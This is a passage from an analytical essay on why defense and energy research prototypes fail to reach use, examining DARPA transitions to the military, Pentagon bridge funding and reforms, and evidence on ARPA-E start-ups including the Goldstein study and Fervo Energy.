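In the third row, the company gains only $50 million from a working sensor, so the trial that was enough before is no longer enough. The company declines even if travelers, airlines and airports together would gain $300 million, which would make society's expected benefit $120 million, far more than the $25 million cost. Stronger evidence could change the company's mind only by raising p above 0.5. The last row shows a pure demand gap, where no evidence can help because the sensor would lose money for the company even if it were certain to work.

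With the same numbers, a funding gap can arise before anyone knows whether the sensor works. Suppose the airport trial costs $10 million and the sensor has an even chance of passing. A pass raises p from 0.2 to 0.4, and a failure lowers it to zero. With b at $80 million, the company gains $7 million if the sensor passes and nothing if it fails, so the trial is worth $3.5 million to the company, which won't spend $10 million on it. Society would gain $95 million after a pass, or $47.5 million on average, which easily justifies public money for the trial. But a fair trial can end the project, and the funder has to accept that result.

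A demonstration can raise p, an engineering subsidy lowers c, and a promise to buy the product, or a rule that makes customers need it, raises b. Designing the sensor to plug into existing radar would reduce d, because the company could sell the two together. In the table, the subsidy and the promised payment each cost the public $6 million on average, since the $15 million payment is due only 40% of the time. But the public pays the subsidy even if the sensor fails, whereas the promise leaves that risk with the company. Another demonstration would not help the sensor in the last row, even if it went well.

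A National Academies list of barriers to new materials shows that real cases involve several terms at once. Low production volumes reduce b, failing to meet all of a user's requirements lowers p or b, and uncertain costs make c hard to estimate. The list also includes the lack of a champion in industry, which no term in the condition represents.

### What the condition leaves out

A champion matters because an organization's decisions depend on several people. The engineers who understand p may have no budget, and the managers who would bear d may have a veto. The radar division could block the sensor even if the company as a whole would profit. An authority gap may therefore prevent adoption even when the condition shows that the organization should want the technology.

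The condition also leaves out timing, including the long wait for money in the defense budget. Even an organization with money can't adopt every project that satisfies the condition. If it has $25 million to spend, and that covers only one of three such projects, the other two must wait. It may also choose to wait until a competitor has shown that the technology works, which costs less than finding out for itself.

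The terms are also harder to measure than the example suggests. A military service earns no revenue from a better sensor, so its estimate of the benefit depends partly on a judgment about future wars. The inventor and the adopter may estimate p very differently. The condition also counts a safe $10 million gain as equal to a gamble with the same average result, but a manager whose career depends on the outcome probably won't see them as equal.

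### Weak prototypes and blocked ones

Some prototypes stop in the valley of death because they are not worth developing further. In AFCEA's *Valley of Death Phase Is Necessary*, an article from an association for military communications and electronics, investors defend the valley as a way to weed these out. They have an interest in saying so, since they make their living by choosing among the survivors, but the basic point is sound. Even the planner in Ford and colleagues' simulation, who funds everything worthwhile, gets only 53 innovations from 834 projects. The number of abandoned prototypes therefore does not show how many good ones were lost.

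A weak prototype may fail technically, or it may work but do nothing that cheaper equipment can't. Society loses little if it is abandoned. A blocked prototype would work and bring society more than it costs, but problems with money, demand or authority keep it from being used. The accounts of the people involved are an unreliable way to tell the two apart, because inventors tend to blame the system and organizations that said no tend to blame the prototype.

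An independent trial in realistic conditions, with the pass mark set in advance, is better evidence. A prototype that fails such a trial was probably weak. If the prototype passes, an investigator should find out what the organization used instead. If the Army bought a cheaper sensor that performed as well, it had a good reason to refuse the prototype. If it kept equipment that misses most small drones, there must be another explanation for the refusal. When another organization later adopts almost the same design after a change of budget or manager, the design was probably not the obstacle.

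The most convincing test of what causes the valley of death would remove one obstacle and leave the others in place. An agency that ranks applicants for follow-on funding could compare projects just above the cutoff with those just below it, since their quality should be similar. If many of the funded projects reached regular use and few of the others did, lack of money was blocking good technology. If both groups mostly failed, the prototypes were weak or something other than money was stopping them. The agency would have to measure use several years after the award, because funding can keep a company in business even if nobody wants its product. Neither Branscomb and Auerswald nor Ford and colleagues attempted such a comparison.

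## How DARPA results reach the military, and why many do not

A DARPA program manager can have a prototype built without the consent of any military service. But putting it into use requires the consent of several officials outside DARPA, some of whom must decide before the prototype has been shown to work.

### From a partner to a program of record

In 2015 GAO found that neither the Department of Defense nor DARPA had a defined policy for managing transitions. A handover to an acquisition program still tends to involve five steps, though they can overlap or come in a different order. The table shows these steps for the imaginary drone sensor from the earlier sections.

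| Step | What has to happen | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | An Army air-defense office follows the work and lends soldiers for trials | The head of the office | The supporter changes jobs |
| Agreement | DARPA and the office write down what the sensor must do, by when, and who pays next | DARPA and the office | The signatures don't bind next year's budget |
| Requirement | The Army states formally that it must be able to detect small drones | Army or joint requirements officials | The wording fits only the equipment the Army already has |
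| Budget request | The Army puts the sensor in its budget proposal | Army and Pentagon leaders, the President and Congress | The money comes late or goes to something else |
| Program of record | An acquisition program gives the sensor a place in its schedule and budget | The acquisition program's manager | Adding the sensor would delay the rest of the program |

The first step depends heavily on individuals. Richardson and colleagues found that successful transitions relied on a small team of champions: the DARPA program manager, the manager at the company doing the work, and the military service official who handles the contract for DARPA. This official works for a possible customer and may know who there has funding.

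Trials with troops can also win a partner. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Congress in *On Science and Technology Posture* (2026) that DARPA had demonstrated autonomous systems alongside Army units in its RACER program. Soldiers who have worked with a machine can argue for it, but a demonstration does not oblige the Army to buy anything.

The second step usually relies on a technology transition agreement, which GAO described in 2013 as a way to hold partners to their commitments. The agreement can specify the test a prototype must pass and the funding the service will request if it passes, but it cannot guarantee that funding because Congress has yet to vote on it.

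An agreement should also specify how mature the prototype will be. Richardson and colleagues reported that many of DARPA's customers complained it stopped work too early, and recommended that DARPA and the customer agree on a readiness level for each product. Nearly 90% of the 1990s products that transitioned had reached level 6 or higher when they left DARPA. The services may therefore rarely accept anything less mature, but the researchers had no readiness levels for the products that did not transition. If most of those had also reached level 6, maturity would explain little about why some products transitioned and others did not.

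In the third step, the military writes down what it needs. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council does this for needs that several services share. GAO reported in February 2026 that the under secretary advises the council on what is technically feasible but cannot make it follow the advice. The wording of a requirement can exclude a technology that would meet the need. If the Army asks for a device that picks up radar reflections at a certain distance, a sensor that detects the sound of motors won't qualify, even if it finds drones well.

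A conference audience asked Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, about the biggest barrier to transition. Zoldi reported that Winchell first answered "It depends", then said that changing the Pentagon's process for setting requirements and buying equipment would help most.

### Where the calendar breaks the handover

The wait of almost two years between a budget proposal and its money does more harm because DARPA's programs and managers are temporary. Suppose a program manager joins DARPA in October 2026 for four years and spends the first year designing the sensor program. The program runs from October 2027 to September 2031, with the range test in its last summer. The manager leaves in October 2030, about nine months before the test. If the Army office waits for the result before it proposes the sensor, the money arrives around the middle of 2033, nearly two years after the program ends.

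Keeping ten engineers together until then, at $250,000 a year each, would cost more than $4 million. A large defense contractor could afford that, but a small company might have to put the engineers on other work or lay them off.

If the Army office proposed the sensor earlier, the sensor would compete with projects that already have test results. If the sensor later failed at the range, the office would have to explain to Congress why it had requested the money.

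Richardson and colleagues found that bad timing could make a good product fail, and that sometimes the only remedy was to wait. DARPA had few effective ways to keep promoting a product after its program ended, particularly once the manager had left. The researchers recommended matching managers' appointments to the length of their projects and encouraging new managers to treat inherited programs as their own. They also thought DARPA should sometimes keep looking for a customer after a promising program ended. In the sensor example, a five-year appointment would have kept the manager at DARPA through the range test, but it would still have ended before the Army's money arrived.

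The Pentagon has programs meant to help technologies across this gap, and Richardson and colleagues urged DARPA to use them. But in 2015 GAO found that DARPA had largely stayed out of them, apart from the small-business programs that the law requires. DARPA said it was hard to meet the programs' conditions within its own three-to-five-year timeframe.

At the other extreme, Winchell's gold standard was a handover in which another government agency began work on a DARPA concept three months before DARPA's own program was due to start. The transition therefore took "negative three months" and cost DARPA nothing. This can happen only when a user already wants the idea and has the money to pursue it.

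### Ten programs and four factors

GAO's 2015 study is the best evidence on why some DARPA programs transition and others don't. GAO randomly selected ten of the 150 completed programs for which it could not work out a transition rate, and analyzed documents from each. For the wider study, it also reviewed Pentagon policies and interviewed officials. Random selection matters because DARPA's best-known successes, such as stealth, would give a flattering picture of how its programs usually end.

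The auditors identified four factors that contributed to success:

- There was military or commercial demand for the planned technology.
- The program belonged to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest.
- The team worked with possible transition partners.
- The team achieved clearly defined technical goals.

GAO considered the first two the most important. Those two were generally visible when a program began, while the other two appeared only after work had started.

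Demand at the start makes a device easier to sell and also helps with the timing of funding, because an office that already wants the device has a reason to budget for it before the final test. If DARPA follows one program with another in the same field, the second can keep the team employed while a military service looks for money, and it gives the researchers another attempt if the first fails.

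The other two factors are harder to interpret. A service is more likely to work closely with a team whose technology it already wants, so collaboration may partly result from demand. Meeting the technical goals is almost a precondition for transition, since few services would take over a device that doesn't work.

Defense One's *GAO* (2015), an article about the study, contrasted RadioMap with DARPA's robotics challenge. RadioMap was meant to show commanders how the radio spectrum around them was being used, and DARPA tested it with the Marine Corps, a likely customer. It used radios and other equipment that troops already had, so a service could adopt it without giving up much. In the robotics challenge, teams competed to have their robots complete tasks from disaster response. Its benefits were likely to come indirectly, from what engineers learned and later used elsewhere. A low transition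 rate would be a fair criticism of a program like RadioMap but a poor measure of the challenge's value.

GAO counted the program to protect ships' hulls that Nextgov described as a failure. The need was clear, because growth on a hull slows a ship and makes it burn more fuel, but the funding still ended. A recognized need evidently does not guarantee that an office will keep paying for the work. The loss of funding does not show whether the technology was weak or the Navy failed to back something useful.

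Ten programs are too few to show how much each factor matters. An obstacle that affects one DARPA program in ten would be absent from about a third of random samples of this size. The sample also includes no programs that DARPA stopped early, so it cannot show whether strong demand helps a program reach completion. And because the auditors looked back at programs whose results were known, the four factors are more useful as questions for a program manager to ask than as a formula for predicting success.

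### The dispute over DARPA's priorities

GAO also criticized DARPA's priorities, concluding that the agency puts its time and resources into radically new technology and makes transition secondary. Stephen Welby, replying for the Pentagon, called transition a "key focus" for DARPA and said several of GAO's findings described the agency's processes inaccurately.

GAO made three recommendations, and the Pentagon declined them all. In one, GAO wanted DARPA to assess transition strategy regularly, as part of the milestone reviews it already held on technical progress. The Pentagon answered in 2016 that DARPA's director already discussed transition from the first briefing onward. By June 2018, DARPA had moved the job of helping managers with transition to a team that reported directly to the director and deputy director.

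GAO also asked for more training, based on courses the Pentagon already had. The Pentagon preferred training tailored to each program because, it said, this suited managers' short stays. But short stays are also a good reason to train managers early. In 2001, Richardson and colleagues had recommended training and mentoring to make new managers effective quickly.

The last recommendation was to publish more technical data from completed programs so that companies could find results and turn them into products. The Pentagon refused to require the use of DARPA's experimental Open Catalog or other government databases. Military secrecy or a contractor's commercial interests can justify withholding data, but without a rule, publication depends largely on program managers who may be about to leave.

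DARPA's defenders can reasonably worry that pressure for transition would lead the agency to take fewer risks in its research. The 1991 initiatives illustrate the danger, since they had a high transition rate but modest impact. The Navy's chief technology officer warned Richardson and colleagues that "you get what you measure" and said any measure of transition should account for risk.

But a project can have an eager customer and still be very risky, as Winchell's own examples show. DARPA ran Corona, a secret program of the CIA and the Air Force to photograph the Soviet Union from space. Both agencies wanted the pictures from the start, but the first thirteen flights failed or carried no payload, and only the fourteenth, in August 1960, brought pictures back. DARPA's long search for a blood substitute has also failed repeatedly, though military doctors would welcome blood that could be stored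 on a shelf. In both cases the difficulty was technical, and asking who would use the result would not have made the research less ambitious.

A target for the transition rate would probably push managers toward safe projects, so the Pentagon had good reason to resist one, but GAO had not asked for one. Training and better records would not have that effect, because they change what happens to a result, not which projects DARPA chooses. GAO's proposed reviews carried some of the same risk as a target. They were meant to inform "program changes, as necessary", and a cautious director could have used them to end projects that had no customer. DARPA could prevent that by accepting "no user yet" as an answer in the early years of a program and expecting a better answer later.

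### When a command wants a technology and no service pays

A US military combatant command, such as the one for the Indo-Pacific, directs operations in its region but relies mainly on the Army, Navy and Air Force for equipment. A commander may therefore want a technology that no service has put in its budget.

Officials in the under secretary's office told GAO, for its February 2026 report, that several times one or more commands had asked for a technology that was ready for transition but didn't get it because no service had budgeted for it. As an example of weak investment by the services, the officials cited the Joint Fires Network, a system for sharing targeting information among the services. Nobody was sure which service should lead development of the prototype, so the under secretary's office had to do it. The officials said the work would have gone more smoothly with the authority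 to direct the transition.

This is an authority gap, but a demand gap may contribute to it. Suppose a shared network costs $60 million and is worth $30 million to each of three services. The network is worth $90 million in total, but a service that paid the whole bill would lose $30 million, so each can sensibly decline and hope that another will pay. Someone with authority over all three budgets could charge each service $20 million, leaving each $10 million better off.

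The under secretary has no such authority. In the defense authorization act for 2020, Congress removed the office's authority to set policy for and supervise the allocation of research money. Officials told GAO that they see only the main totals of the services' research budgets and usually have less than two weeks to review them. After that, they must rely on persuasion, even when the services spend too much on similar things. For example, Congress had shown interest in combining the services' separate work on alternatives to GPS, but the office could not direct the services to do it.

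Congress has given three other kinds of Pentagon office, including the one that oversees test ranges, the power to certify parts of the services' budgets. If the under secretary had that power, officials might notice that a command's technology was missing from the budget before it reached Congress. A service could still argue, perhaps correctly, that it needed the money more for something else.

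GAO's evidence on this point comes mainly from officials who would gain power if Congress followed GAO's advice. GAO doesn't count the technologies that commands asked for and didn't get, so the size of the problem is unclear. The Joint Fires Network shows that the gap exists, but it is a prototype without a lead service, not a finished DARPA product that went unused.

### Fair tests and the equipment they threaten

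Sometimes a service has the money and the need for a new technology but already owns something that does the job less well. Winchell said in May 2026 that a new technology can displace what the military already has if it gets a fair test of what matters to troops. He added that many people avoid setting up such tests because they "don't want things to be displaced".

The office that runs the Army's radar could lose money, staff and influence if the drone sensor did better, even though the Army as a whole would gain. That loss is the displacement cost, d, in the adoption condition. Instead of openly rejecting the sensor, the office could arrange a test that looked rigorous but that the sensor would lose. It could hold the test in open country, where radar works well, and leave out city streets, where buildings hide low-flying drones.

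Winchell didn't name any program that had lost in this way, and DARPA has an interest in blaming the test when a service rejects its work. A DARPA team could also design a trial around its own prototype's strengths. An independent trial with a pass mark set in advance would guard against both problems, especially if the troops who would use the equipment helped write the trial.

Services also have better reasons for caution. Richardson and colleagues described DARPA's military customers as often "extremely risk averse" and tied to a fixed schedule of events, so an acquisition manager who turns down a half-finished prototype may be trying to deliver on time. Recent experience suggests that taking on unfinished technology can be risky. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) examined a fast-track route for programs that should take no more than five years. Of the 40 programs that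 entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technologies. Nine programs that started with more than one such technology had made limited progress in maturing them.

### Bridge money and the experimentation fund

The Pentagon's most direct response to the budget delay is the Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT) program. It began in fiscal year 2022 and pays for the first production of technologies that have finished development, until regular budget funding arrives. Only small businesses and companies with $500 million or less in defense contracts can receive the money. The Pentagon has used it, for example, to help small companies deliver more mine-detection sensors for uncrewed vessels.

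APFIT has grown quickly. Michael told Congress in May 2026 that it was now a program of record in law and that a 2025 act had given it another $1 billion. In the previous year it had provided more than $800 million to 32 projects, or about $25 million each. These figures show that money is reaching companies. To judge whether APFIT bridges the valley of death, Congress would also need to know how many of the products the services later buy with their own money.

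APFIT would pay to produce the imaginary sensor only after its development is finished. When the DARPA program ends, the sensor is a prototype that has passed a range test, and someone still has to make it rugged and complete the design. APFIT can shorten the wait once that work is done, but it leaves the first gap after DARPA largely open.

The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, or RDER, worked at an earlier stage. The Pentagon created it in 2021 to pay for prototypes and experiments that would help the services fight together. Engineers and troops were to test and improve each prototype over 12 to 24 months. The under secretary at the time said this could get equipment into the field at least two years sooner. The services proposed most of the projects, the under secretary's office chose which ones it would fund, and the services then managed the work.

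The services told GAO why they disliked the arrangement. Navy officials were frustrated that the office chose some projects that didn't match the Navy's priorities. Army officials had first understood that RDER money would add to their own research budget, and they called it "free money". In fiscal year 2024 they learned that the Pentagon would cut their other research funds to offset it, so a service that took part would in effect be paying for projects the office had chosen.

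In June 2025 the Pentagon proposed canceling RDER. An official in the under secretary's office told GAO that senior leaders no longer considered it a priority, though the office would finish projects already under way. RDER had reported a high transition rate for 2023, but that evidently wasn't enough to protect it. Central authority was also only a partial remedy, because the under secretary's office could start projects the services hadn't chosen but still needed the services to manage them and keep paying for them afterward.

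### The acquisition changes of November 2025

In November 2025 the Pentagon announced much broader changes to how it buys equipment. Several address weak points in the handover, and the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* describes them in detail.

| Obstacle | Planned change | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Money comes too late | New portfolio acquisition executives can move money between projects | Congress allowing more freedom within the budget |
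| Requirements exclude new designs | Buyers can accept equipment that arrives sooner but doesn't meet every requirement | Officials accepting the risk |
| Long studies delay a program's start | Experiments and demonstrations replace formal comparisons of alternatives | Fair tests |
| Companies can't count on later orders | Larger, longer contracts and purchase guarantees | Stable budgets |
| Leaders leave too soon | Program leaders in acquisition stay longer | The services' personnel rules |

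The first change could help a DARPA prototype most. A portfolio executive who manages a group of similar programs could move money to the drone sensor soon after the range test, without waiting for a new budget. But that executive would also be responsible for the radar program and might hesitate to take money from it. Replacing formal studies with demonstrations could get new technology considered sooner, but Winchell's complaint about unfair tests would apply to demonstrations too. Longer terms for acquisition leaders won't keep a DARPA program manager in place.

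The Pentagon has also reorganized its research agencies. Michael told Congress that DARPA and several other innovation bodies now work under a single chief technology officer, a post he holds, and that he had cut the list of critical technology areas from fourteen to six. The reorganization may reduce duplication among the agencies, but it changes less about how DARPA's results reach the services, because DARPA already reported to the under secretary and the services still prepare their own budgets.

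There is little evidence yet on what the changes have achieved. In its July 2026 assessment of 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs, GAO reported that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years. The changes can't be judged by that figure, because they were announced only eight months earlier and most of the delay built up before then. The figure is also for large weapon programs, not DARPA projects. But GAO found in 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms that were also meant to increase speed.

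Most programs in the GAO assessment reported problems with their acquisition workforce and were not replacing staff who had left, so fewer people may be available to examine a new DARPA prototype and fit it into an existing system. GAO also recommended that fast-track programs either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. If the services follow that advice, they should have fewer delays, but they will have more reason to turn away a DARPA prototype until someone else has paid to finish it.

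## How ARPA-E results reach energy markets, and why many do not

Without a government buyer, an ARPA-E team has to find investors, a manufacturer and paying customers, and each may wait for the others to commit first.

### A market plan in place of a buyer

ARPA-E asks its teams to think about the market while they are still in the laboratory. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which the National Academies produced at Congress's request, describes how this worked in SWITCHES, a program to develop better power transistors, which control electric current in cars, motors and the grid. Its first projects began in 2014. Three of the program's four tasks were technical: making a crack-free base material, growing a semiconductor layer on it, and demonstrating working devices. The fourth was to complete a technology-to-market plan. ARPA-E also set a price target of under 10 cents per ampere, or $10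 for a 100-ampere transistor, so that the new devices could match silicon on cost.

The program director worked with technical contractors and technology-to-market staff. They were in touch with each project team at least ten times a year through quarterly reviews, site visits and calls. ARPA-E canceled two of the 14 projects within two years.

However, the Academies' committee found that most large power electronics manufacturers had no part in the program, so it lacked suitable "catchers" to take up the technology if it succeeded. A good three-year project would still need another two to five years of funding to become a manufacturable product, and most of the companies involved were too small to pay for that. A market plan doesn't solve this problem, because only the team that writes it is committed to it.

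ARPA-E's SCALEUP program covers part of those extra years by making further awards to teams the agency has already funded. The agency announced the first two awards in September 2020, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020). Natron Energy received $19.9 million for sodium-ion batteries, and Bridger Photonics received $4.6 million for detecting methane leaks from the air. *ARPA-E's new focus* (St. John) reports that ten companies had won a total of $70 million by the following spring.

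Such a grant was meant to supply evidence that would persuade others to pay for a factory. Natron's chief executive, Colin Wessells, explained at the time that the company would run one assembly line and measure its reliability, output, quality and costs. If the results were good, he said, investors could justify paying for a factory with up to 20 copies of the line. The Department of Energy also had a loan office with about $40 billion to lend, and its head asked SCALEUP companies how the grants could help them qualify for a loan.

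### Why a working technology can fail to sell

A company's first full-size plant is often the most expensive it will ever build. The geothermal company Fervo Energy expects the first phase of its Utah power station to cost $7,000 per kilowatt of capacity, or roughly $700 million for about 100 megawatts, according to McCarthy's *Fervo Energy’s IPO is a milestone for next-gen geothermal*. Fervo hopes to reach $3,000 per kilowatt eventually, which would cut the cost of the same capacity to $300 million, but it first has to build plants at the higher cost to learn how to reduce it.

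Few investors in young companies want to pay for that lesson. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) recounts that venture capital firms rushed into clean technology between 2006 and 2008. Returns were low because development was slow, plants were expensive and startups had to compete with established producers of the same electricity and fuel. Most of the venture money then left. Arunava Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, told Physics Today that venture capitalists can make six times their money in five years from software. That is a return of about 43% a year, which a company building power plants is unlikely to match.

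Energy products also compete mainly on price. A customer may pay more for a better phone, but electricity from a new kind of plant works the same as electricity from an old one. In power electronics, silicon had more than 95% of the market when the National Academies examined SWITCHES. The committee expected the largest manufacturers to consider a new material only when a competitor seemed likely to beat silicon by a wide margin.

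The price a new product has to beat can also fall while the company is building its factory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that established batteries sell for $100 per unit of storage. A new battery costs $150 per unit to make on a pilot line but would cost $80 in a large factory. The factory costs $1 billion and makes 10 million units a year, so at a price of $100 it would earn $200 million a year and pay for itself in five years. If the price of established batteries falls to $85 during construction, the factory will earn only $50 million a year and take 20 years to pay for itself, even though the new battery works as promised.

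Customers also don't pay for the cleaner air and more stable climate that clean energy brings to everyone. Majumdar said that "without selling, the pipeline is clogged," and suggested closing this demand gap with a tax on carbon emissions, clean energy standards or government purchases of low-carbon products.

Funding a large demonstration doesn't ensure that a market will follow. Physics Today reports that five big solar plants, built with the help of $4.6 billion in federal loan guarantees, were still running in 2020. Of five government-backed projects to capture carbon at fossil-fuel plants, only the smallest succeeded. Solar power had benefited from decades of research, tax credits and steady policy, while carbon capture suffered from technical problems, cost overruns and inconsistent support.

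### Twenty-five start-ups from 2010

The most careful published test of ARPA-E's effect on companies is the study by Goldstein and colleagues, which appeared in the journal Nature Energy. They assembled data on 1,287 American clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010 and sorted them into four groups:

- 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010, the agency's first year of operation
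- start-ups that ARPA-E turned down that year but publicly "encouraged"
- start-ups with 2010 awards from the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, an older part of the Department of Energy that mostly supports established lines of research
- other clean-technology start-ups, which had neither kind of award and did not appear among the ARPA-E applicants.

The encouraged applicants came from a list of 100 unfunded projects that ARPA-E had posted online, equal to 18% of its rejected applications. They were therefore probably stronger than most of the companies ARPA-E turned down, but they had started from a weaker position than the winners. Before 2010, 56% of the winners had filed a patent and 56% had raised venture capital, compared with 38% and 18% of the rejected group.

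Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for these differences, and for each company's age and line of business. They also repeated the analysis on 238 companies matched on the same characteristics. The table gives results from this matched sample, which includes 23 of the 25 winners.

| Outcome | ARPA-E winners compared with other clean-technology firms | Rejected applicants compared with other clean-technology firms |
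|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–2014 | About twice as many (likely range 1.5 to 3.2 times) | No clear difference |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 | No clear difference (likely range 0.7 to 5.1 times as much) | About one-tenth as much |
| Bought by another company or listed on a stock exchange | No clear difference | Less likely |
| Survival to the end of 2019 | No clear difference | Less likely |

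The winners clearly led in patents. Start-ups with awards from the older office did not, so federal money alone probably doesn't explain the lead. The winners did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not measurably better than the other two groups. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that ARPA-E had not fully solved the valley of death for start-ups within 10 to 15 years of their founding.

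"No clear difference" is a weak finding because the study had only 25 winners. The central estimate is that the winners raised about 1.9 times as much venture capital as similar firms, but the data are also consistent with 30% less or five times as much. Goldstein and colleagues called the result tentative and hoped someone would repeat the study with more companies.

The start-ups may also have faced worse odds from the beginning. ARPA-E looks for risky ideas that other funders neglect, and companies with such ideas should find it harder to raise money. If so, doing as well as an ordinary clean-technology firm is an achievement. Goldstein takes this view in eeNews Europe's *Call for UK cleantech version of ARPA*, saying that ARPA-E appears to help riskier start-ups "reach the same levels of success" as less risky ones.

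Physics Today collected several other objections from ARPA-E's supporters. The agency said the study ignored companies that grew out of university research. One of them, the battery company QuantumScape, was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director and by then an investor in ten of its start-ups, said the study had missed $230 million of venture capital. Adding that sum and the money raised by QuantumScape and four other spin-offs would nearly double the study's total of $984 million. Goldstein replied that she had included only companies that already existed at the time of the award so she could compare similar companies. Her rule is right for measuring what an award does for an existing start-up, but it leaves out one of the main ways a university project can reach a market.

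Danielson also found more failures among the start-ups than the study had. He said that an acquisition is usually a sign of failure, because the owners often sell the technology for far less than they spent on it. If he is right, counting acquisitions as successes made some companies look more successful than they were.

Majumdar objected to the standard itself, saying that ARPA-E's job was to do research that might become the foundation of new industries and that it was never meant to carry companies across the valley of death. That may be a fair defense of the agency, but it leaves open who should help companies across.

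### The Academies' 2026 evaluation

When the National Academies first evaluated ARPA-E, the agency had only about three years' worth of completed projects, so it was too early to expect much evidence of technologies in use. MIT Technology Review reported that the 2017 evaluation found 25% of teams had raised more money, about half had published in scientific journals and around 13% of projects had produced patents.

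The Academies published a second evaluation in August 2026, again at Congress's request. The table compares its main totals, as reported in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026), with earlier totals from St. John.

| | 2016 | May 2021 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E funding | $1.3 billion | $2.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Projects | About 500 | Nearly 1,200 | Over 1,700 |
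| Companies formed | – | 92 | At least 173 |
| Private follow-on funding | $1.25 billion | $5.4 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Private dollars per ARPA-E dollar | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The last row is calculated by simple division, and the definition of private funding may have changed between the dates. The rise is still what one would expect if companies need years to attract large investors, but it doesn't show that ARPA-E has become better at choosing projects. The total may also depend on a few big companies. Fervo alone raised nearly $2 billion before it went public, equal to about 13% of the $15.2 billion.

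A total also can't show what would have happened without ARPA-E, so the committee compared companies that won awards with companies that applied and lost. The winners had more patents and more follow-on funding in the years after the award, according to the Academies' news release, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026).

The committee also found, according to Grist, that around 40% of grants led to "crowding in", meaning that other companies tried to copy a technology after a start-up had shown it was feasible. A start-up can go bankrupt after its competitors have learned from it, and a study that follows only the start-up would record a failure and miss the benefit.

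The committee recommended that Congress raise SCALEUP's budget from roughly $40 million a year to $120 million, in addition to the rest of ARPA-E's budget. It found few other sources of money for energy companies at that stage. It also found that a large majority of program directors had never worked at a start-up, and that hiring had shifted toward people late in their careers and people from national laboratories. Because ARPA-E depends on start-ups to bring its results to market, it has good reason to hire more directors who have worked at one.

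ARPA-E paid for the committee's evaluation, and the National Academies disclosed that two members had conflicts of interest. One worked with a firm that invests in early-stage clean energy, including some ARPA-E-funded technologies, and the other supervised researchers with current ARPA-E awards. The Academies said they could not find equally qualified people without a conflict. These ties are a reason to give more weight to the comparison with losing applicants than to the committee's praise, though they don't make the findings wrong.

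### What the comparisons can show

Although their headline results differ, both studies found that the companies ARPA-E funded did better than those it rejected. The less favorable result in 2020 came from comparing the funded companies with ones that had never applied.

Comparing ARPA-E winners with rejected applicants can seriously overstate the effect of the grants, because ARPA-E tries to pick the best proposals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 companies apply. Ten are strong and have a 70% chance of raising private money, and the other ten have a 20% chance. A grant doesn't change either group's chances. A skilled program director gives awards to eight strong companies and two weak ones. On average, 60% of the winners and 30% of the rejected companies will then raise money. The winners do twice as well even though the grants had no effect.

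| Compared with | What the comparison can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | Whether winners do better than others who wanted the same award | Whether the award helped or the director chose well |
| Start-ups with another federal award | Whether ARPA-E's companies do better than others with public money | Whether ARPA-E's companies had riskier projects |
| Other clean-technology firms | Whether ARPA-E's companies end up ahead of the industry | How far behind they would have been without the award |

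Goldstein and colleagues reduced the selection problem by using encouraged applicants and adjusting for earlier patents and funding, but they could not remove it. An earlier study of ARPA-E, which they cite, found that program directors relied mainly on their own judgment, so the qualities that won an award may not appear in any data set. This reliance on judgment also makes it hard to compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff score. A lottery among SCALEUP applicants that the agency rates about equally would provide better evidence, and it need not cost more if the program cannot fund them all.

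Together, the studies are good evidence that ARPA-E either picks better companies than the ones it rejects or makes the companies it picks better. They don't reliably estimate how much of the difference came from its money and advice.

Neither patents nor private investment shows that anyone uses the technology. Investors expect future sales, some of which will never happen, and a patent can go unused. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee that proposed ARPA-E, told Physics Today that some inventors file four or five patents where one would do, to impress a funder or a boss.

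Companies that keep the rights to an invention must report to ARPA-E each year, for at least ten years, on what they are doing with it. But the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) found that ARPA-E did not check these reports. In a sample of 20 awards with 62 inventions, reports were missing for six inventions. The auditors chose the awards by judgment, not at random, so the result can't be applied to all of ARPA-E's projects. The audit also tested compliance with a rule on manufacturing in the United States and did not measure adoption. Still, most manufacturing begins after an award has closed, sometimes years later, when ARPA-E's visits have stopped. ARPA-E accepted the criticism and has started to confirm that the products in the reports exist.

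### Fervo Energy

Fervo shows how far a company can get when buyers are waiting. It uses horizontal drilling from the oil and gas industry to reach underground heat in places where ordinary geothermal plants wouldn't work. Water heated underground drives turbines and then goes back down to be reheated.

| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First ARPA-E grant | $1.18 million |
| 2022 | Second ARPA-E grant | $4.5 million |
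| 2023 | Pilot plant for Google starts in Nevada; construction begins in Utah | – |
| 2024 | Department of Energy demonstration award | Up to $25 million |
| March 2026 | Loans and other financing for the Utah plant, Cape Station | $421 million |
| May 2026 | First sale of shares to the public | $1.9 billion |
| September 2026 | First 33 megawatts at Cape Station enter commercial operation | – |

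The federal sums come from a database that Smith describes for the EFI Foundation, an energy research group. ARPA-E's two grants total $5.7 million, or about 0.3% of what Fervo raised privately before it went public. Small early grants can matter more than their size suggests, but ARPA-E was one of several public supporters. O'Brien and Mailloux (2026) also credit a federal fellowship program for entrepreneurs and Utah FORGE, a government test site where Fervo developed some of its techniques. According to ThinkGeoEnergy, the larger ARPA-E grant supported storing energy in the underground reservoir and adjusting output to demand, rather than an ordinary geothermal plant. It would therefore be wrong to credit ARPA-E with all of Cape Station.

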